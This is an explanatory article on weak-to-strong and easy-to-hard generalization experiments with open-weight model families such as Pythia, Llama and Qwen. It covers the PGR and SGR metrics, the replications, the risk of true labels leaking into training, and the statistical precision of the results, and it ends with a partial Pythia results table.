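# Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization experiments on open-weight model families

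## What do weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard experiments measure?

Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization experiments test how well a large language model learns when it could benefit from better supervision than it gets. In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a large model on the answers of a smaller, less accurate one. In an easy-to-hard experiment, they train a model on easy problems with correct answers and test it on hard problems. AI developers worry about having to train systems whose work people can no longer check, and both designs imitate that situation. Much of the research uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further because their trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are public.

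To make an assistant, developers first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text, from which it learns to predict the next word or word fragment. They then train it further on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score well. This further training depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and the worry is that they may not always be able to. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human raters could not reliably say whether the code does what the user asked, or whether it is safe to run. People already face milder versions of this difficulty. *The Unreasonable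 Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that doctoral students and PhD holders get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong.

Researchers can't score a model on items that nobody can label correctly, so they choose tasks whose answers they already have and withhold some of those answers from the model.

### Unreliable labels on every item

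Burns and colleagues at OpenAI developed the weak-to-strong design. It requires two pretrained models of different strength and a set of items with known answers.

1. The researchers divide the items into two halves. Related items, such as several questions about one passage, go into the same half.
2. They fine-tune the small model (that is, continue its training on this one task) on the first half, with the true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
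3. The weak supervisor predicts an answer for every item in the second half. These predictions are the weak labels.
4. The researchers fine-tune the large model on the second half with the weak labels in place of the true ones. This model is the strong student.
5. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. This copy is the strong ceiling.
6. They score all three models on separate test items, against the true answers.

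Without a split between the weak supervisor's training data and the data it labels, the supervisor would label items whose true answers it had already seen, and its labels would be more accurate than its ability warrants. On yes-or-no tasks, the student usually receives soft labels, which give the supervisor's probability, such as 0.7 for "yes", instead of a bare "yes".

This procedure rewards the student only for agreeing with the weak labels, including the wrong ones, so a student that agreed with all of them would get exactly the supervisor's score. Burns and colleagues hypothesize that any accuracy beyond that comes from pretraining. In their view, the large model already has most of the ability, and the weak labels mainly indicate which task it should perform.

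Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the strong ceiling 80% and the student 70%. The student gained 10 of the 20 available points, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does only as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as true ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. It exceeds 1 if the student beats the strong ceiling, which can happen because of noise in the test scores or because training on the true labels went badly.

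PGR is the share of the accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers, so it can be lower for a more accurate student. In a side experiment on images, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs. They then trained a linear classifier on those labels, using features from each of two newer vision models. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the photographs. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The second reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. The second student's accuracy was 3.5 points higher, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was 11.2 points higher. PGR is also sensitive to noise when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.5.

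### Reliable labels on easy items only

The supervision in an easy-to-hard experiment is incomplete because it covers only the items that people can label with confidence. The experiment does not deliberately add wrong labels to the training data.

Hase and colleagues rate every item for difficulty and drop those of medium difficulty. They train one copy of a model on easy items and another on the same number of hard items. A third copy gets no training and no worked examples, only the question; its score is the zero-shot baseline. They then test all three copies on hard items that neither trained copy has seen. The definition of hard depends on the dataset. In ARC, a collection of American school science questions, grades 3 to 5 are easy and grade 8 is hard. From MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, they take science, mathematics and computing questions, and treat high-school questions as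 easy and college questions as hard. In GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems, those with solutions of two or three steps are easy and those with six to eleven steps are hard. They also measure difficulty by expert ratings, the kind of thinking a question requires, the length of the question and answer, and one measure computed from models' errors. These measures correlate only weakly with one another, so a question that is hard by grade level may well be easy by length.

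"Training" here covers fine-tuning a small set of added parameters, fitting a linear classifier to the model's internal activations, and placing eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. For the first two methods, Hase and colleagues used only 160 training items because hard data was limited. Their MMLU selection has 603 college questions, and most of those had to be kept for testing.

Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR), with all scores taken on hard test items:

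SGR = (easy-trained − zero-shot) / (hard-trained − zero-shot)

If the untrained model gets 50% of the hard items right, the hard-trained model 60% and the easy-trained model 58%, then easy training recovers 8 of the 10 percentage points gained by hard training, and SGR is 0.8. A negative SGR means that training on easy items made the model worse at hard ones. A value above 1 means that training on easy items improved accuracy on hard items more than training on hard items did, which can happen when the hard items have more labelling errors.

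Easy-to-hard experiments can rank items by their difficulty for people or for models, and the choice changes what the experiment imitates. Burns and colleagues used both measures in an appendix. For chess puzzles, they used the puzzle's Elo rating, which reflects how often human players fail it. Language tasks have no such rating, so they defined an item's difficulty by the smallest model that answers it correctly, provided that every larger model does too. For example, if four models are ordered from smallest to largest and only the second gets an item wrong, the item has the difficulty of the third. This measure is convenient, but the aim is to learn about human supervisors, and an item that people find easy may be hard for a model.

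PGR and SGR have similar formulas but different zero points. PGR's is the score of a weaker model trained on the task, while SGR's is the score of the model being evaluated, before any training on the task. Hase and colleagues chose their baseline because, in their experiments, a large model without task training often did far better than a small trained one. The student in the earlier example scored 70%, for a PGR of 0.5. If the same model would have scored 75% from a prompt alone, the weak labels made it worse, even though it closed half the gap by the PGR formula. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors did score below the same model without fine-tuning. Without a zero-shot score for comparison, a PGR is therefore little evidence of whether the weak supervision helped.

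It is still unclear which design is closer to the real problem, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Easy-to-hard is a case of covariate shift (the questions change between training and test, but the correct rule does not), while weak-to-strong is mostly a case of noisy labels. Human supervision of a very capable system would probably involve both. Experts make most of their mistakes on hard items, but they may not know which items those are, so they may be unable to leave them out.

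### The first results, on GPT-4 models

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues published experiments on base models from the GPT-4 family. These models share an architecture and a pretraining dataset, but the largest took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself. The researchers tried every kind of pairing on three types of task.

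The first type was language classification, using 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, sentiment and inference. The researchers converted each dataset to yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers so that guessing would be right half the time. With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, PGR stayed above 20% even for very weak supervisors and much larger students. It rose with both supervisor size and student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

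Chess puzzles gave a different pattern. The model had to write out the best next move, and the weak label was the move to which the supervisor gave the highest probability. The researchers used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisors, another 50,000 to train the students and 5,000 for testing. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor it was lower with larger students.

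In the third task, reward modelling, the model had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a human rater preferred. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's own comparison data, half to train the supervisors and half for weak labels. This task is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants, and it had the poorest results. PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the gap between supervisor and student was small.

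Of the paper's two best-known claims, the one that students outperform their supervisors almost everywhere holds across all three tasks. The other, that recovery grows with student size, holds only for language classification, and the chess results contradict it. The paper also gives different figures for the size of the recovery. In the introduction, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovers about half the gap on language tasks, while a later section gives a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

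The paper's most striking improvement raised that later figure, the median PGR for this pairing, to nearly 80%. It came from adding an auxiliary confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions when they conflict with the weak labels. The result is more credible because the researchers kept GPT-4 and most of the datasets out of the tuning of their methods. However, the term slightly hurt the performance of smaller students, and none of the paper's methods worked in every setting.

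Burns and colleagues also name two ways in which their setup may be easier than the problem it represents. First, a future system trained on a great deal of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, including the rater's mistakes. The GPT-4 models had no comparable practice at predicting the errors of small language models, so they were less likely to copy their supervisors. Second, people have discussed simple science questions on the web for decades, so a model has in effect seen good answers to many of the test tasks during pretraining, and a few poor labels may be enough to elicit them. Pretraining text would contain no such examples of abilities beyond the human level. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this second point, since its students had seen no classification labels in pretraining and still beat their supervisor, but it concerns photographs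 and simple classifiers.

### What open-weight models add, and what they lack

Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat these experiments as published. The GPT-4 base models are not public, the reward-modelling data is proprietary, and the plots label the language datasets with numbers instead of names. Open-weight models remove most of these obstacles, and other groups have since run versions of the experiment on them. Anyone can rerun a published experiment on the same parameters, or change one setting and measure the effect. Researchers can also read the model's internal activations, as Hase and colleagues did to fit linear classifiers.

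The third advantage is the size ladder, a set of models from one family that differ mainly in number of parameters. Researchers can use smaller models as weak supervisors and larger ones of the same design as strong students, and they can hold the data fixed while varying model size. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), which is not a weak-to-strong study, trained four base models of one family, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematical solutions under the same protocol, and attributed the differences in generalization to the models' capability.

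The model families Pythia, Llama and Qwen recur in this literature. The research group EleutherAI built Pythia more for scientific comparison than for performance. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes on the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments) each, and released 154 snapshots of every model from its training. They trained each size twice, once on the full text collection and once on a version without near-duplicates. Llama is Meta's family. The survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) traces its sizes through successive generations, and *LLMs4All* (2025) gives the range from Llama 3 to Llama 3.3 as 1 to 405 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3 generation has six dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and two mixture-of-experts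 models, which use only a fraction of them (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The dense models are the most evenly spaced in size of the recent families, and *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) recommends them for studies of scale for that reason.

| Family | Sizes (parameters; M = million, B = billion) |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B |
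| Llama 1 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B |
| Qwen3, dense | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B |
| Qwen3, mixture of experts | 30B (3B in use per token), 235B (22B in use per token) |

These model families span a much smaller range of training compute than OpenAI's models, which covered a factor of ten million, so trends are harder to detect. All Pythia models saw the same amount of text, so their training compute grows roughly in proportion to their size, by a factor of about 600 from the smallest to the largest, excluding the parameters that encode the vocabulary. The dense Qwen3 models span a factor of about 50. The larger models in a family can also be close in ability. On MMLU, the fine-tuned Llama models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) score 69.4% at 8B, 83.6% at 70B and 87.3% at 405B. In a weak-to-strong experiment with a gap of only 3.7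 points, like that between the two largest models, a one-point error in the student's score would shift PGR by more than 0.25. Models in a family can also differ in more than size. For example, the Qwen team trained its smaller assistant models partly on the outputs of its larger ones.

A model with open weights may not have open training data. Pythia's training data is public, including the order of the batches. For Llama 2 and the other models in their study, Hase and colleagues could not rule out contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. A contaminated model may answer a hard question from memory, and its success would then be wrongly attributed to the easy training data.

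Open models also trail the strongest closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its aggregate capability index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of three months, and its *Open-weight models* page lists a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. These averages describe the best open model at any given time, but most models in the ladders are older or much smaller. On the same index, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model, from July 2025, scores 145.8, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, and 158.2 for GPT-5.5.

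## Does a strong open model outperform the weaker model that supervises it?

A strong open model usually outperforms its weaker supervisor on ordinary classification tasks. In 2024 EleutherAI repeated the language-classification experiment of Burns and colleagues with two open-weight models, and the student beat its supervisor on every dataset that left room for a difference. In a larger study of 12 model pairs, students also beat their supervisors on average. It is less certain how much the weak labels contributed, because a large model can often do part of a task before any training on it, and only some of the studies measure this initial ability.

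### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI's interpretability team used Qwen1.5 0.5B, from an early generation of Alibaba's Qwen family, as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B, which is 16 times as large, as the student. They used the 22 public datasets from the original experiment, with two versions of the science question dataset SciQ, one with a supporting passage and one without. Two additional datasets brought the total to 25.

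EleutherAI divided the data into four parts. As in the original design, one trained the supervisor, one trained the student and one was for the final test. The supervisor also labeled the fourth part, which the team used for early stopping. A model's performance on new items often peaks partway through training, so researchers score it at intervals on items outside the training set and keep the version with the best score. EleutherAI allowed up to three passes through the training data and scored the student against the supervisor's predictions, so the true answers did not influence which version the team kept.

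Both models were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. For each chosen matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W (up to a constant factor on BA). The rank, which was 8 here, is the number of columns in B and rows in A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many. LoRA saves a lot of memory, which is why small research groups favour it. It also limits how far the student can move from its pretrained state, which might make the supervisor's errors harder to learn. EleutherAI's post doesn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

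The team measured performance by ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" item a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off above which a score counts as "yes". If a supervisor ranks the items well but scores nearly all of them above a cut-off of 0.5, its accuracy is poor despite its high AUC, and a student could beat that accuracy just by shifting the cut-off. Shifting the cut-off doesn't change AUC, so a student with a higher AUC than its supervisor is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

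On four datasets (three about ethics, plus the science questions in OpenBookQA), the supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. Near-perfect science scores are surprising for a model with half a billion parameters, and the yes-or-no versions of these datasets may give the answer away. On each of the other 21 datasets, PGR was above zero, so the student beat its supervisor. If the two were equally good, 21 wins out of 21 would happen by chance about once in two million attempts. The comparisons are not fully independent, since two of them share the SciQ questions and all of them share the same pair of models, but chance is still a very unlikely explanation. PGR varied widely across datasets.

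EleutherAI's replication tested a single pair of models from two developers, whereas the original tested many sizes of one family. It also left out the chess puzzles and reward modelling, where the original results were weakest. Its standard training objective included the log-confidence loss, so its main result does not test plain fine-tuning on weak labels. At the team's chosen weight, the student's target on each item is the average of the supervisor's label and the student's own current prediction (rounded to yes or no). The added loss probably matters little to the basic finding, because it gave no clear advantage over plain training in the team's own comparison.

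### OpenAI's code and later experiments

Burns and colleagues released code with their paper so that other groups could start such experiments, and OpenAI announced a $10 million grants programme at the same time. The code covers the yes-or-no classification tasks and the experiment on photographs. For language, it supports only open-weight models: four sizes of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, and first-generation Qwen models with 1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters.

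The user gives the program a list of models ordered by size. The program trains every model on the true labels, then trains each one again on labels produced by every smaller model and by the model itself. By default it draws 20,000 items from a dataset, splits them in half and trains each model for two passes in batches of 32. A run in which a model learns from its own labels is a useful reference because the supervisor and student are equally strong.

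Burns and colleagues warn in the instructions for their code that it is "not well tested" and does not use exactly the paper's settings. They promise qualitatively similar results only with large gaps in model size and several seeds (repeated runs with different random choices). A single run with two models of similar size may therefore fail to show the effect, and this would be weak evidence against it.

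The accompanying analysis script computes PGR only for pairs in which the strong ceiling beats the weak supervisor, then takes the median. This restriction is sensible because the formula can give misleading values otherwise. For example, if the supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling 68% and the student 66%, PGR is 2, although the student is the worst of the three. But the median then describes only pairs in which the larger model showed an advantage, so anyone who reports it should also say how many pairs were excluded.

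Later work has reused both the code and the design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the code's default settings and uses GPT-2 and Qwen 1.8B to supervise Qwen 14B. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to autonomous AI agents, which proposed and tested training methods.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a paper about how similar different models' mistakes are, contains the most informative of the later experiments. It follows EleutherAI's set-up, again with the confidence term, but replaces the single pair with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. Using each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the original datasets produced 180 trained students. On average, the supervisors answered 79.2% of test items correctly, the students 82.5% and the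 strong ceilings 86.3%. The students therefore recovered 3.3 of the 7.1 points between the supervisors and the ceilings, a PGR of about 0.46 when computed from these averages.

*EnsemW2S* (2025) compares a strong student, Qwen2.5 7B, with a combination of weaker models. The tasks are school science questions (ARC), questions about qualitative relationships (QuaRTz) and multiple-choice mathematics. The researchers trained several small models and combined their answers. The combination performed about as well as the 7B student trained on weak labels, and sometimes better. In most cases the small models' total size was comparable to the student's, so the comparison is fair in that respect. A student's lead over one weak supervisor may therefore be no larger than the gain from combining several weak supervisors' answers.

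| Study | Supervisor → student | Tasks | Student against supervisor | Score of untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Many pairs within the GPT-4 family | 22 classification datasets, chess, reward modelling | Better in almost all pairs | For 7 classification datasets and chess |
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B → Llama 3 8B | 25 classification datasets, 4 of them saturated | Higher AUC on 21 of 21 | Not reported |
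| *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* | 1–3B → 7–9B, 12 pairs | 15 classification datasets | 82.5% against 79.2% on average | 75.1% on average |
| *EnsemW2S* | Small models → Qwen2.5 7B | ARC, QuaRTz, multiple-choice mathematics | About equal to several supervisors combined | Reported |

These studies are not fully independent because they share many datasets. The 15 datasets in the study of 12 pairs all come from the original 22, as do most of EleutherAI's 25. All of the datasets are public and most are older than the student models, so the students in any of these studies may have seen test data during pretraining. The replications do establish that the effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models.

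In all the classification experiments described so far, the student's training and test items come from the same dataset, except in some *EnsemW2S* tests that move from easy items to hard ones. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains strong models on weak labels for human preferences between answers, then tests them on other preference datasets without further training. Students that looked successful on the original dataset failed to carry the improvement over to the others. The paper gives evidence that training on weak labels pulled the strong model towards features peculiar to the source dataset, at the expense of more general ones. A student can therefore surpass its supervisor on one dataset without having learned the preference that the dataset is meant to capture.

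### Did the weak labels teach the student anything?

Hase and colleagues object to PGR because a large model may beat the trained supervisor before any training of its own, and that objection applies here too. EleutherAI reports no score for Llama 3 8B before training on the weak labels, so its 21 positive results are consistent with two different explanations. Llama may have started below its supervisor and learned the task from the weak labels, or it may have started well above, become somewhat worse by copying the supervisor's mistakes, and still finished ahead.

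A zero-shot control separates these cases. The trained student has to beat both its supervisor and its own zero-shot score. If it beats the supervisor, it has done more than copy. If it also beats its own earlier score, the labels were of some use. The second comparison can be expressed as a share, like SGR but for weak labels:

Share gained by training = (student − untrained student) / (strong ceiling − untrained student)

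*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the figures needed for this calculation. Before training, the students averaged 75.1%, 4.1 points below the supervisors, so the untrained students did not already outperform the trained supervisors on these tasks. Training on weak labels added 7.4 points, and training on true labels would have added 11.2. By the formula above, weak labels gave about two-thirds of the benefit of true ones.

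| | Accuracy | Gain over untrained student |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 75.1% | – |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% | 7.4 |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% | 11.2 |

For these models the objection fails on average, since the weak labels did help. But the same figures raise a different doubt about the experiment, because the "strong" student was worse at the task than its supervisor when training began. The supervisor had already trained on true labels, and the student had not yet trained on any. More than half of the student's improvement, 4.1 of 7.4 points, only brought it level with its supervisor. Only the remaining 3.3 points should count as weak-to-strong generalization. In the future case that the experiment imitates, the model might be better than its supervisors from the start, and these averages provide little evidence about what weak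 labels would do then.

Hase and colleagues found the reverse order, probably in large part because the studies were designed differently. They used models of up to 70 billion parameters and very small training sets. Some of their tasks, such as college-level science, are likely to be hard for a small model even after training. The study of 12 pairs used students of at most 9 billion parameters and easier language tasks, which a small model can learn to do well with enough training examples. Whether the objection applies therefore depends on the task and the models, so each new experiment has to check it.

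An untrained score also depends on the prompt. A base model may be able to answer a question and still score badly because the prompt doesn't show the answer's format. Weak labels would then improve the score by teaching the format alone, and comparing against the untrained score would overstate what they taught. Worked examples in the prompt make this control stricter. Burns and colleagues tested prompts with no examples and with five correctly labelled examples on seven of their language datasets. Both kinds of prompt gave poor results for most model sizes. For the largest models, however, prompting with five examples was competitive with fine-tuning on true labels on many of the tasks, so very little supervision was needed to bring out abilities those models already had.

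They then put weak labels on the five examples. Prompted this way, the largest students did at least as well as they did after ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better. For models of that strength, a high PGR on a familiar language task may reflect the model more than the labels. The researchers suspect that prompting works especially well on tasks the model has seen in some form during pretraining.

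Weak labels most clearly did harm in chess, where some students ended below their own zero-shot scores. The pretraining data for these models included chess games in the notation that the puzzles use, all played by people rated 1800 or higher, a good club standard. A large model could therefore continue a game fairly well before it saw any puzzles, and training on a tiny supervisor's labels lowered its score.

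A mean gain of 7.4 points over 180 runs can include losses on particular datasets, especially those where the student already scores well before training. A full report of the control would therefore give the untrained score for every dataset and every pair of models.

### True labels that leak into training

The researchers in these experiments have the true answers, which the people they are imitating would not have. If those answers influence any decision about the student's training, the result will look better than it should.

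Early stopping is the most direct way to keep a student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. A student's accuracy against the true answers can rise early in training, then fall as it begins to reproduce those mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw this decline in pairs with a large gap in strength, often well before the end of the first pass through the data. Because the student had not yet seen any item twice, it was learning general patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual items, as in ordinary overfitting.

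A researcher who tracks the student's score on true labels can stop training when that score peaks. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that this raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over stopping based on weak labels, which is a legitimate method. In reward modelling, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. Some of the apparent advantage is noise, since the highest of many slightly random scores is probably high partly by chance.

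Using weak labels to decide when to stop training requires no ground-truth labels, but it can let training run too long. The method selects the version of the student that agrees best with the supervisor on new items, and perfect agreement would mean copying the supervisor's errors as well. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and likewise concludes that the strong model should avoid excessive training on weak supervision.

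The replications use two methods to decide when to stop training without true labels. EleutherAI uses the supervisor's predictions to choose when to stop, as Burns and colleagues did for their language tasks. Burns and colleagues' released code has no early stopping; it trains for two passes over the data and, by default, scores the model only once, at the end. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also trains for two passes.

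Tuning can also introduce labels that a real supervisor would lack, though less visibly. This happens when researchers try several learning rates (the size of each training step), numbers of training passes or weights for an added loss term, and keep the setting with the best true test score. Burns and colleagues say they checked students against the true answers many times while developing their methods, which is why the model and datasets they held back matter. A group that adopts published settings unchanged avoids most of the problem but inherits whatever tuning went into them. Comments in the released code describe its learning rates as not particularly tuned. EleutherAI used a learning rate of 0.0005 for the supervisor and 0.00008 for the student and does not explain how it chose them.

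Leakage of the size that Burns and colleagues measured would distort the recovered share (PGR) more than it would distort the finding that students outperform their supervisors. In the study of 12 pairs, supervisor and ceiling are 7.1 points apart, so 10 points of PGR correspond to about 0.7 points of accuracy. The students led their supervisors by 3.3 points, so most of the lead would remain even if a leak of that size had gone unnoticed. Leakage matters much more when researchers compare two training methods whose PGR differs by 5 or 10 points, because careless stopping alone can produce a difference that large.

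## Does the recovered share of performance grow with model size?

On language classification, Burns and colleagues found that PGR grew with the size of both the supervisor and the student. Experiments on open-weight models of different sizes have not settled whether this holds outside OpenAI's models. In these experiments, a better supervisor usually produces a more accurate student, but PGR shows no reliable trend. Small models often score close to chance and close to one another, which makes their PGR mostly noise.

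### Three ways to vary size

Researchers can enlarge only the student, only the supervisor, or both at a fixed size ratio. Enlarging only the student imitates a future in which AI systems improve and their human supervisors do not. Enlarging only the supervisor is like replacing lay raters with experts. Enlarging both resembles a plan in which each generation of AI systems supervises the next.

A larger student has a higher strong ceiling, which widens the gap between supervisor and ceiling. PGR rises only if the student's lead over the supervisor grows by a larger factor than that gap. In the AlexNet experiment the lead grew by a smaller factor, so the more accurate student had the lower PGR.

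A larger supervisor gives better labels and leaves the ceiling where it was. The effect on PGR is easier to see if the formula measures shortfalls from the ceiling:

1 − PGR = (strong ceiling − student) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

With a ceiling of 80%, improving the supervisor from 60% to 70% might lift the student from 70% to 75%. PGR would stay at 0.5 because the student's and supervisor's shortfalls from the ceiling would both halve.

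When the weak and strong models grow at a constant size ratio, the accuracy gap between them still changes. There is little gap to recover if both models are small enough to score near chance or large enough to be nearly perfect. How the recovered share changes with size therefore depends on how hard the task is for that model family.

These trends are easy to confuse. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tests a method for training models to give better answers, using models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The gains were larger when a 3B model supervised a 7B model than when a 1.5B model supervised a 3B one, which the paper attributes to the larger student. But the supervisor was also twice as large, so this comparison shows what happens when both models grow. The paper also found that a 7B student gained more from a 7B supervisor than from a 1.5B one, and it attributes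 this to the smaller gap in capability. But for a given student, a better supervisor also means a smaller gap, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The effect of model size can also depend on the amount of weakly labelled data. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) studies students that learn to match another model's predictions over 8 to 512 billion tokens of text. A student larger than its teacher outperformed it only when this data was limited. With enough data, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis of simple regression models that the student's gain depends jointly on its width (how many features it can use) and the number of weak labels, with an intermediate number of labels working best. A trend across model sizes measured with one amount of data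 may therefore not hold for another.

Pretraining also matters. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B. Later checkpoints beat their 1B supervisor but early ones did not, even though all had the same number of parameters.

### How precise is a PGR?

A narrow gap magnifies noise in PGR, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect. An accuracy score has sampling error because the test contains a limited number of items. For a model with accuracy p on n items, the standard error (the typical size of that error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the supervisor's score and the ceiling are treated as exact, then

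standard error of PGR ≈ standard error of student's score / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60% on a 1,000-item test, the student 62% and the ceiling 64%, PGR is 0.5. The student's score has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Dividing that by the 4-point gap between supervisor and ceiling gives PGR a standard error of 0.38, so the result is compatible with both no recovery and complete recovery. If the scores are instead 60%, 75% and 90%, PGR is still 0.5, but its standard error is only about 0.05.

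The other two scores have errors of their own. If the errors are independent, the fuller formula is

standard error of PGR ≈ √(σ_S² + PGR² × σ_C² + (1 − PGR)² × σ_W²) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

where σ_S, σ_C and σ_W are the standard errors of the student, ceiling and weak supervisor. In the narrow example this raises the error from 0.38 to 0.47. Independence is too pessimistic, however, because all three models answer the same items and tend to fail on the same ones. On a yes-or-no task, if the student and supervisor gave the same answer to 90% of the items, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.0 point. It would be 2.2 points if their errors were independent. Even an error of 1.0 point is a quarter of a 4-point gap.

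Adding test items reduces the standard error slowly. By the simpler formula, reaching a standard error of 0.1 would take about 15,000 items in the narrow example and about 200 in the wide one. Averaging PGR over repeated runs can also mislead, because a run with a gap near zero may have a huge positive or negative PGR that dominates the average. It is safer to average the three scores across runs first and compute PGR from those averages.

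Supervisors with near-chance accuracy cause a different problem, which extra test items do not solve. Their labels contain almost no information about the right answers, so any performance the student recovers must come from what it already knew.

### The Pythia ladder from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

*EnsemW2S* is mainly about combining several supervisors, but its baseline experiments pair one supervisor with one student. They cover all 15 pairings of six Pythia models on two datasets: QuaRTz, which has two options per question, and ARC, which usually has four. Guessing scores about 50% on QuaRTz and 25% on ARC. The researchers trained every model for five passes through the data and ran each pairing three times.

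They divided each dataset in two ways. In the random split, the supervisor trained on one half and labelled the other half for the student. In the easy-hard split, the supervisor trained on easy questions and labelled hard ones for the student. They tested all the models for this split on hard questions. To rate difficulty, they repeatedly trained Pythia-160M on part of a dataset and counted its errors on the rest.

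The models in this ladder generate the text of an answer, whereas the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments classified language items as yes or no. The result tables therefore include two kinds of accuracy. Token accuracy is the share of words and word fragments in the answer that the model predicts correctly. Option accuracy, which should be used for PGR, is the share of questions on which the model assigns the correct option a higher probability than the others. The "oracle" column is the strong ceiling, evidently also in option accuracy, since Pythia-410M scores 59.2% on QuaRTz as a ceiling and 59.3% as a supervisor. The paper does not define another column, "Option Acc (on w2s)", but the name suggests the accuracy of the weak labels on the student's training questions.

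On the random split of QuaRTz, the 70M and 160M models, which supervise nine of the 15 pairs, scored between 49% and 52%, so they were guessing. Their students scored between 50% and 52% regardless of size, even though the 2.8B model reaches about 73% with true labels. The pair with a 70M supervisor and a 160M student has a PGR of 1.6, but only because its ceiling is just 0.6 points above the supervisor's accuracy. These nine pairs show nothing about recovery except that students did not learn the task from chance-level labels.

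Only six pairs have a supervisor that had clearly learned something. The PGRs below come from the average scores. The error estimates use the simpler formula and assume 784 test questions. That number is inferred from the paper's single-run scores, nearly all of which correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 784.

| QuaRTz, random split | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR | Standard error of PGR |
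|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M → 1B | 59.3% | 56.2% | 63.4% | −0.75 | 0.43 |
| 410M → 1.4B | 59.7% | 56.3% | 68.8% | −0.36 | 0.19 |
| 410M → 2.8B | 58.3% | 55.7% | 73.4% | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| 1B → 1.4B | 62.0% | 58.9% | 68.6% | −0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1B → 2.8B | 62.1% | 61.5% | 73.3% | −0.05 | 0.16 |
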